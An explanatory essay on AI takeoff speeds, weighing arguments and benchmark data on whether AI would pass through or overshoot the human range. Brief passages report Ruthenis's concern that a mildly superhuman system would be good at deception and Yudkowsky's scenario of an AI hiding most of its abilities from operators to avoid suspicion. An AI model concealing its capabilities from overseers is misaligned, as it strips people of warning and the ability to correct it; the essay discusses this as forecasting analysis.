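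Byrnes argues that a brain-like system would not spend years near human level on its way to superintelligence. In his view, such a system can't simply copy human understanding from text. It has to learn from scratch, and any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would probably also have kept it from learning a language or doing useful research. By the time it can do those things, it has overcome most of the obstacles. He challenges people who expect a gradual climb to name an ingredient that would improve slowly but still let the system do impressive things in the meantime.

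This argument doesn't require AI to improve itself, which sets it apart from some older ones. Bostrom summarises the speed of progress in a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Yudkowsky's argument has relied heavily on optimisation power. He thinks human brains and institutions are so inefficient that AI would become much better than people at AI research and then improve itself rapidly. Byrnes's argument relies on recalcitrance, which he expects to be low once someone finds the right algorithm. He thinks an AI that is superb at AI research will already be superb at most other things, so self-improvement would come too late to matter much to the argument.

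Much of this depends on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes. He acknowledges this, and also that he may be wrong about language models. But if a new method did need only a tiny fraction of the available compute, developers could overshoot human level just by using the hardware they already had.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

Greenblatt agrees with Byrnes that there is plenty of room above human level. He doubts that AI would get there in one jump, because people would have weaker and less efficient versions of a new method before they had the finished one. An early version might need a thousand times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, though it would do better than people at some tasks. Large developers would run it anyway, probably in combination with language models. Greenblatt therefore expects that someone will use a huge cluster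 to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

A thousand lifetimes is 10²⁷ operations, about twice the size of the large run of 2025. If the first useful version needs that much, it will use most of the compute a leading developer can afford, leaving little to carry it far beyond human level. Researchers will free up some compute as they make the method more efficient, but by then a roughly human-level system will already be in use.

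Greenblatt also argues that a simple algorithm does not imply a short period of research. He says someone could explain the core of modern language models in a guide of about 30 pages, yet the field took many years to get where it is.

Another participant in the exchange supported him with an argument from evolution. Natural selection proceeds by small changes, each useful when it appears, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that help even when others are missing. If there were twenty such parts, researchers who had found half of them might have an AGI that was very expensive to run, or about as able as an unskilled worker. The participant conceded that one of the parts could provide most of the benefit. The order in which people discover the parts also matters. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies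 a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes replied that a half-finished version of the new method would attract little interest. Language models can already do a great deal, so people will pay attention to the new system only when it does something language models can't, and by then it may be almost complete. He also doubts that developers could make the early versions useful by adding the imitation that language models rely on. For example, when Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means. A module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would probably get in the way of her learning.

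If Byrnes is right about this, better language models make a sudden overshoot more likely, because a rival would have to be more capable before anyone noticed it. But by then language models would also be doing much of the world's mental work, unlike in the world he pictures, where superintelligence appears while things are much as they are today.

Byrnes returned to the question of efficiency in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Greenblatt's picture is more plausible if new methods start out very inefficient and improve through thousands of small discoveries, whereas Byrnes's is more plausible if researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find a method. Byrnes thinks the second happened with language models. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correct choice of its settings, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved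 training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

Byrnes's estimate of algorithmic progress is much slower than that of other researchers, who have reported that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. He relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The paper investigates an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Its small-scale experiments on the main innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten, and a survey of other innovations added less than another factor of ten. Byrnes attributes most of the rest to improvements whose benefits grow with scale, chiefly the switch to the transformer. If the transformer's efficiency advantage over the older design were ten times as large for the models of 2025 as for the much smaller models of 2018, the usual method of measurement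 would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times the $73 it costs to train nanochat. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these guesses to show that the total is compatible with his view.

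Byrnes calls himself far from an expert on training language models and doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence either way. The analogy also depends on where the history starts. Researchers had worked on neural networks for decades before the transformer, and a history that began with those earlier designs would look much more like Greenblatt's long climb. The finding about scale still gives some support to the idea of an overshoot. If a new design's advantage grows with size, as the transformer's did, the first large run may be much more capable than its developers expected.

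### A weak general system that nobody recognises

Even if a weak version came first, people might not realise what they had. Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is either present in a system or absent. He compares it with Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, which a system cannot partly have. In his view, a general intelligence can form new abstractions in an unfamiliar field and use them to plan, while a lesser system can only recombine those it already has.

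He doesn't expect a system to become superintelligent the moment it acquires this ability. At first the general component might have little compute and little influence over the system's behavior, which would still come mostly from learned shortcuts. From the outside, the system would look like another very capable model without general intelligence. As its developers kept training it, the general component would gain influence. By the time they noticed, the system might already be far more intelligent than they were.

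Ruthenis adds a version of the argument from spare compute, which he calls an "agency overhang". Developers already give language models far more compute and training than he thinks a minimal AGI would need, but they don't train them to pursue goals in a deeply general way. If developers learned how to encourage that, general intelligence could appear and grow far beyond the human level within a few steps of a single training run.

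In the discussion of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, one critic asked whether humans have this all-or-nothing property. If they do, it clearly hasn't made them superintelligent, so an AI's sudden jump in ability might also end at or below human level. Developers would then have a chance to study the system before it became stronger. Ruthenis agrees that humans have the property but says their brains' limited resources hold them back. An AI might have similar limits at first, but he sees no reason its developers would stop there, since they wouldn't know they had reached that point. He accepts that an AGI might stall slightly above human level, which he considers dangerous enough.

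The critic then suggested increasing the resources of nearly human-level systems very slowly, so that people would notice when one became mildly superhuman. Ruthenis thinks this could work in principle, but worries that even a mildly superhuman system would be dangerous and good at deception.

His argument works only if gains are very rapid and developers fail to recognize general intelligence. Even if developers don't know whether a model has general intelligence, they can notice that its reports have gone from worse than a junior employee's to better than a department head's. If that improvement takes several models and a few years, they will see it happening. The critic expects something like this, because even if generality has a threshold, the complexity and breadth of what a model has learned probably increase gradually both before and after it.

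Tests of how well models handle unfamiliar problems could help settle the matter. Another participant predicted that such tests would show modest ability in existing language models and steady improvement, with no sudden jump from nothing to human level. Ruthenis discusses a test in which developers train a model only on knowledge up to a certain date and ask it to make discoveries that came later. If the discoveries came a few years after the cutoff, the model might succeed by combining existing ideas, and if they came eighty years after, most humans would fail too. Developers could still test a series of models with several gaps between cutoff and discovery, and see whether the scores rise steadily or jump.

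## The case that AI would pass through the human range step by step

People rarely build a powerful technology without first building a slightly worse version of it. If the same is true of AI, the first system to pass any given level will only just pass it, and some models will fall within the human range. People who expect this can still think far more capable systems will follow soon.

### A slightly worse version first

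The economist Robin Hanson was already arguing with Yudkowsky about this in 2008. Hanson saw intelligence as a collection of many parts that people improve separately, which would make it hard for one project to get far ahead through a single discovery. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in the debate. Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* revisits some of Hanson's arguments and adds new ones. (A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from limited effects to transforming the world.)

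Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, which will be nearly as valuable. If a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have justified raising half as much to train one that would only transform it, because six months of enormous profits would have repaid the cost. With many developers looking for such opportunities, few should go unused for long.

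Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even his "slow takeoff" would be far faster than that.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the post, and Yudkowsky objected to nearly every step. For instance, he doubted that AI could double the economy in four years when governments restrict house building and migration and are slow to approve medicines. This is a reasonable objection to the growth forecast, but it matters less to the question of how capable AI would be, because an AI could design houses as well as the median architect even if regulations stopped anyone from building them.

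### The arithmetic of repeated scale-ups

The part of Christiano's argument that concerns level can be written as simple arithmetic. Suppose a model needs effective compute L to match a beginner and W × L to match the best human, and each training run uses s times as much as the last. Let C be the last run that falls short of the beginner. The next run uses sC, which is enough to match a beginner but less than sL. If s is no larger than W, then

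L ≤ sC < sL ≤ WL

and the run must fall inside the human range. If s is larger than W, a run can fall short of the beginner and the next can exceed the best human.

Suppose the human range spans one order of magnitude of training compute, a width made up for illustration. If the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, each yearly step is 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is too small to skip the range, although a single 30-fold step, at about 1.5 orders, could. The table shows how often a step would skip the range if the bottom of the range were equally likely to lie anywhere between one run and the next.

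| Size of each step | Orders of magnitude | Average number of runs inside a range one order wide | Chance of skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0% |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 30-fold | 1.5 | 0.7 | 32% |
| 1,000-fold | 3.0 | 0.3 | 67% |

Better algorithms make the steps between models larger. The retrospective on Cotra's forecast reported that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who trained one model a year would have about a 3% chance of skipping the human range if it spanned one order of magnitude of effective compute.

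Competition makes the steps smaller for the field as a whole. If five equally advanced developers each make a 30-fold step in compute every two years or so, and they take turns at even intervals, someone sets a new record about every five months with roughly twice the compute of the previous one. Each developer might skip the human range, but the field couldn't skip any range wider than 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute. This depends on the developers being close together, since models from rivals that are years behind the leader don't fall in the gaps between the leader's models.

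### Davidson's gap in effective compute

The arithmetic is of little use without knowing roughly how wide the range is. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated something related in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. An AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

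He estimated the gap from several weak pieces of evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. The gap would be larger if, as in Cotra's horizons, simple tasks need only a few seconds of experience before feedback arrives and the hardest need a month. It could also be smaller, because an AI that can't do most of a job may be hard to use for any of it, so it might have to be quite capable before it could do even 20% of the economy's tasks.

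Davidson also used data on brain size, which suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points. In an extrapolation he calls heroic, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to close the gap. A model ten times larger might need a hundred times the training compute.

Davidson's gap runs from the tasks that are easiest for AI to the hardest, whereas the human range runs from weak to strong performance on one task. His brain-size figures allow a rough comparison. The difference between an IQ of 70 and one of 130 would correspond to a brain about three times larger and about ten times the training compute, which is one order of magnitude instead of four. The conversion is crude, since people with high IQs don't have brains three times the size of other people's, and most of the difference between them must come from something else.

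The range from novice to expert within a task could also be much narrower than the spread between tasks. For example, the range might be half an order of magnitude of effective compute on every task, while the points at which different tasks become feasible are spread over four orders. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI would go from novice to expert at bookkeeping in six months, and perhaps three years later it would do the same at surgery planning, also in six months. AI would gradually take over more kinds of work across the economy, while people in each occupation would see it overtake them within months. A wide gap of Davidson's kind therefore supports a gradual takeover of the economy more than a long period of human-level performance at any one job.

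Davidson estimated the time to cross the gap in three ways. With only human researchers and investors pushing AI forward, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing four orders would take eight years. His full economic model, in which AI does a growing share of AI research, gives about five years. When he ran the model 10,000 times with varying assumptions, the median was about three years. All three estimates end with an AI that matches human professionals, a higher standard than the median person. Davidson expects the step from there to AI that far surpasses professionals at nearly everything to take less than a year.

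### What developers aim for

Another argument for gradual progress is that developers want to build something useful. Yudkowsky often points out that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as humans and achieve almost nothing by comparison, which suggests that a small change in design can greatly change ability. Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, at which they did well enough, rather than for usefulness. The ability to do science appeared later, in humans, as a by-product. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so they should find moderately useful designs long before extremely useful ones.

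AI developers are aiming for systems that can do work people already do. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it described how the model could fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It also reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers choose data, tests and rewards with such jobs in mind, which makes their systems better at this kind of work and encourages developers to measure success as an employer would.

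The wish to sell a system affects which tasks developers choose more than how well the system performs them. A customer record is either correct or incorrect, so a model can't score much higher than a careful clerk at keeping one. It can still become faster. Astra needed about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. On other tasks, customers have no reason to want a human standard. A company that pays for a chip design wants the best one available, and a developer can reward a model for designs better than any engineer has produced. The wish to sell a system therefore wouldn't hold it near human level, though working from human examples might.

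Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the human case is still evidence about what is possible. Evolution added a modest number of genes to an ape, and the result could eventually build nuclear reactors, though evolution had not selected for that ability. Some designs must therefore generalise far beyond the tasks that produced them. Developers trying to build an office assistant could come across such a design, though they would probably have sold many less general assistants by then.

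### Step sizes on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to check whether progress has come in small steps. The index combines each model's results on many tests into one score, adjusting for how hard each test is. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

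On this scale GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. The record therefore rose by about 41 points in three and a half years. The steps between successive records were much smaller, as those from the first months of reasoning models show. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.)

| Record model | Release | Score | Gain on previous record |
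|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | At most 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |

GPT-5 then added at most 2.9 points. The record has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year, so even a gain of 6.6 points is less than six months of progress. Some of the smaller gains are within the margin of error. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for o1, 140.9 to 143.7, overlaps with the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which starts at 142.6.

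Epoch AI found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, at roughly the time developers began to rely more on reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. This important new method made progress nearly twice as fast but did not produce a jump equal to several years of progress. That fits Greenblatt's view that weak versions of a new method come first.

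Competition seems to have had the predicted effect. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles a separate index, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The new model was a sizeable improvement for OpenAI but didn't raise the best score in the field.

These results support gradual progress on average, but they don't show that the steps are small compared with the human range. The scale is arbitrary, so only the distance between two models is meaningful, as Globaia notes in its chart of the index, and nobody has marked where a human beginner or expert would fall. At the current pace, AI would take nearly three years to cross a human range 40 points wide, and many models would fall inside it, but o1 could have skipped a range three points wide.

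An average can also hide sudden changes. If a model's score on one test out of forty rises from 10% to 90%, its average rises by only two percentage points. A person whose job resembles that test would notice a much larger change than the average shows.

### Secret development

Epoch can only score models that it or others have tested, so the index doesn't include systems that developers keep to themselves. Suppose a developer trains five models, each with twice the effective compute of the last, and releases only the fifth. Outsiders would see a 32-fold jump, enough to skip the human range if it is one order of magnitude wide. The developer's staff would see every step, so human-level AI would have existed without most people seeing it.

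Christiano's argument about profits suggests that developers wouldn't hold a model back for long, because they could be selling it. A developer might still wait if a release would help rivals copy its method, or if it thought the next model would be worth far more. Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale.

He also worries that a system might hide its own abilities. An AI that could conceal 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to do nothing suspicious, since its operators might notice the other 5%. An AI that could conceal everything might be only slightly more capable, but it would no longer have that reason, and the first system's behaviour would have given operators no warning. So developers could be surprised even if AI passed through the human range step by step.

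### Sudden gains in efficiency

The scale-up calculation depends on effective compute growing by a limited factor each time. A discovery that made training a hundred times more efficient would increase effective compute by that factor at once, and a developer with a large data centre could use the whole gain in its next training run. Byrnes expects spare compute to let AI overshoot the human range in this way.

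Davidson puts the chance of a substantial discontinuity around the human range at about 6%, defining it as more than ten years of progress at previous rates happening on one occasion. AI could skip a narrow human range with a far smaller jump. His simplest model has progress of half an order of magnitude a year, so ten years of progress is five orders, while a jump of little more than one order could be enough to skip a range one order wide. If his 6% is right, the chance of skipping such a range must be at least somewhat higher, though his estimate doesn't show by how much.

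Yudkowsky gives several examples of sudden success. DeepMind's AlphaGo broke the trend in Go-playing ability even though little of its technology was new. A later DeepMind system, AlphaFold 2, predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists expected, even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them. These cases show that one skilled team can get well ahead of a field. But both concern a single ability, and a general system needs many. A sudden improvement in one ability changes the system's overall level much less, unless all the others depend on that one.

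### Parts that only work together

Yudkowsky's most serious objection is that a system with 95% of the right components may have far less than 95% of the ability. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane didn't fly under their own power, even slowly. If general intelligence is like that, there may be no slightly worse version that is useful.

Many tasks depend on several abilities in a less extreme way. If a job has twenty steps that all have to go right, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will finish the job about 1% of the time. If each new model halves the error rate per step, the next four will finish 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% of jobs. Someone who looked only at finished jobs would see a useless system become a fairly reliable one in a few generations, but still with several models in between. AI would skip the human range only if a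 single missing component accounted for nearly all the difference in performance, or if each model improved on the last by much more than in this example.

Self-improvement could be a component of that kind. Christiano argues that before AI is great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement with a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. An hour before the first nuclear pile could sustain a reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced very little power.

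The comparison shows that a small difference in ability can have huge consequences, but how quickly they follow depends on the length of a generation. A generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas an AI that improves AI has to run experiments and train new models, which can take months. Davidson's model includes this feedback, and in most simulations AI still takes years to get from 20% of tasks to all of them. But the model doesn't allow for an ability that appears only when the last component is in place, because Davidson assumes that AI improves continuously as researchers put in more effort.

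## The case that scaling would stall below human level

AI can pass through the human range only if it keeps improving for long enough, and some researchers expect progress to stop first. They could mean that scaling alone will stall, so that more compute, data and parameters no longer make today's kind of model much more capable, or that AI as a whole will stall, whatever else developers try. Most of their arguments are about scaling alone, and some of these sceptics are building other kinds of systems that they expect to succeed.

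### The supply of text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which is called pre-training, and then train it further with reinforcement learning. Larger models need more text for pre-training, but the amount of text people have written is limited.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument at a large AI conference in December 2024. He said that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet, so pre-training as researchers knew it would end. Researchers at Epoch AI had estimated earlier that year that the public stock of usable human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

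By a rough calculation, even a large stock of text doesn't last long. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, a developer who increases parameters and text in equal proportion needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text to use five times as much compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest run used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and compute grew fivefold a year. The stock of 300 trillion tokens would run out in less than four years, and one ten times as large would last only about three years longer.

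Much of what people know never reaches the internet. A November 2025 essay, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives the example of psychotherapy. Therapists rarely share recordings of their sessions, so a model has almost nothing to imitate. Confidential negotiations and factory work with obscure tools leave equally few records.

Models can also produce their own training data. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, 2026) warn that a model trained on another model's writing may get worse or soon stop improving. They prefer examples that software derives from something reliable, such as theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the data shortage fairly smoothly by letting systems learn from their own actions, in simulations and in the real world. That seems plausible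 for programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the work. It is much less clear for psychotherapy, where the effects of a session may take months to appear and a bad session could harm a patient.

### Slow learning and fixed weights

Models would need less text if they learned as much from it as people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while a large model may train on more than 100,000 times as many. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a similar comparison between people and AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay generously assumes that a human professional practices 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which adds up to 23 years of playing time. On those figures, the human still learned more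 than 2,500 times faster.

Scaling can't always make up the difference, because some kinds of experience are scarce. A new manager has to learn how a team works from a few weeks of meetings, and no developer can supply 2,500 times as many meetings. But the comparison with AlphaStar leaves out the head start that evolution gives human players. It also leaves out that a developer needs to train an AI only once before copying it, so slow learning is a smaller obstacle in work that changes little and leaves plenty of records.

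A model also stops learning when its training ends, because its weights no longer change. An assistant that spends a year at a company therefore gains only what it can keep in its notes. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student written advice. According to *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, some top StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar's results levelled off because they had played it often enough to find its weaknesses. An AI that can't learn between games might lose a hundred-game match to a player it would beat over five games.

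Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that language models have a deeper limit, and compares them with pocket calculators. Training can move a model's weights anywhere within the range its architecture allows, but neither training nor longer thinking extends that range. Thomas concludes that progress depends more on better theory than on data or scale. But the range of a large transformer is enormous, so this limit would keep AI below human level only if some important human ability lay outside that range.

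### Ord's calculation for reinforcement learning

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pre-training of GPT-4, was available only briefly, and developers put much of their additional effort into reinforcement learning. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks they will soon be unable to afford much more of it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he starts from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

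o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute to think before answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in thinking. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

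Ord then converts thinking into pre-training. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that 1,000 times as much compute in use achieves about as much as 100 times as much in training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much pre-training as the one before. Putting these together, one step of that size takes a factor of

10² in pre-training ≈ 10³ in thinking ≈ 10⁶ in reinforcement learning

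Reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that developers could increase it greatly without adding much to the total. The table sets pre-training compute at 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
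| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row, where reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training. Another millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute by about half a million, which Ord rounds up to a million. xAI used 200,000 chips to train Grok 4. Ord calculates that a run a million times larger would need five years of the world's electricity production and, for every one of those chips, five new data centres the size of the one used for Grok 4.

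*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* uses this result to argue that even a gain users might not notice is out of reach. This understates the gain from Ord's millionfold increase in compute, which would be comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The result depends most on the slope of the reinforcement learning chart. If better methods doubled the slope, a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of a million times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions that the slope comes from a handful of data points and that outsiders lack many details of how OpenAI trained the models. It also cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it trained o1,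 because it was a small part of the cost.

Ord's conversion from thinking to pre-training may not hold for today's models either, and his electricity figure assumes today's efficiency. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, which together make a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. If reinforcement learning benefited fully from both, effective compute could grow a millionfold in just under ten years without more spending.

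Developers can also let models think for longer, but then they pay for the extra compute every time someone uses the model. Ord adds that this gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, for example, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost.

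Ord explains the poor returns in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During pre-training, a model finds out after every token what the right one was. Much of the text is predictable, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token. During reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, the result provides

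H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches a maximum of one bit when p is a half, and falls to 0.08 bits when the model already succeeds 99% of the time. On a task that takes a million tokens, the model gets at most a millionth of a bit per token.

These are limits on how much a model could learn, and Ord warns against drawing strong conclusions from them. Finding out whether a proof works may be worth more than learning the exact wording of a careless online comment. Developers can also give credit for partial success. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise but does little to broaden their abilities, whereas pre-training improved thousands of skills at once.

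In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord suggests that scaling might become "half as big a deal" as before, but he doesn't predict that AI will stop below human level. He expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, so continued rapid progress in 2026 doesn't refute him.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks predicting text is the wrong way to learn how the world works. He believes an intelligent system needs a world model that lets it predict the consequences of an action before taking it. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models that learn from video and other sensory data.

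LeCun has compared the amount of data used to train a language model with the amount a young child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through sight alone, 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One second of looking at a wall is much like the next, and people blind from birth develop ordinary general intelligence.

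Thomas makes a related point about cause and effect. Someone who only watches a barometer will notice that its needle drops before storms, but the same records would also fit a world in which the needle caused the storms. Pushing the needle down and seeing whether a storm follows would show whether it does. Watching alone can't in general show what would happen if someone intervened. This is a serious problem for a system that learns only by observation, but much less so for one that can act and see the results, or read about people's experiments.

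LeCun has also argued that language models drift into error because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of n tokens avoids such errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 23,000-token answer would succeed about once in ten billion attempts. Yet DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about that many tokens per AIME problem in 2025 and solved most of them. Such models can notice and correct mistakes, so an error need not ruin the answer.

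In January 2022, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly by 2023. This was a weak test of his wider view, since describing what happens to an object is much easier than picking one up. In September 2026, the French magazine *Alliancy* quoted him as still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

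### Unfamiliar problems and the ARC tests

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data and fail on others. In one early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1. A person would have seen that the task was to copy whatever appeared. Marcus concluded that AI needs explicit symbols and rules alongside neural networks.

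François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed a test in response to a similar concern. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and published the first set of ARC puzzles to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A made-up example of a rule is to colour each shape according to how many holes it has.

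For years, scaling barely raised scores on these puzzles, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. A preview of o3 scored 76% that December, and 88% with far more compute. Solving them this way was expensive. Ord said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that his ten-year-old could do one such task and that a person hired online would probably charge less than $5 for it. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at about half a dollar per puzzle.

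ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules, but at least two people solved each one within two attempts. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

For ARC-AGI-3, the designers replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try actions, learn what they do, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games. The best AI score was 0.5% in March 2026 and about 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with different software. The table gives its results at four levels of reasoning effort, with the total cost of each test.

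| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the standard software, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other software preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. With the official software, no leading model got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Running Astra at higher effort costs less because it then needs fewer moves.

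Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that rival developers can't use the software behind the 99.9% score, so the standard score is fairer for comparing companies. The higher score also matters for judging what an AI system can do, because people use models together with software. The September results are the latest verified scores to have drawn wide attention, although OpenAI and Google have both released newer models.

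Even a score of 62.7% is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening. Marcus has long said that AI needs symbols, and LeCun that it needs a model of its world. Astra built simple versions of both while it played, without any change to its weights. This partly supports their views about what intelligence requires, but counts against the idea that language models can't acquire those abilities.

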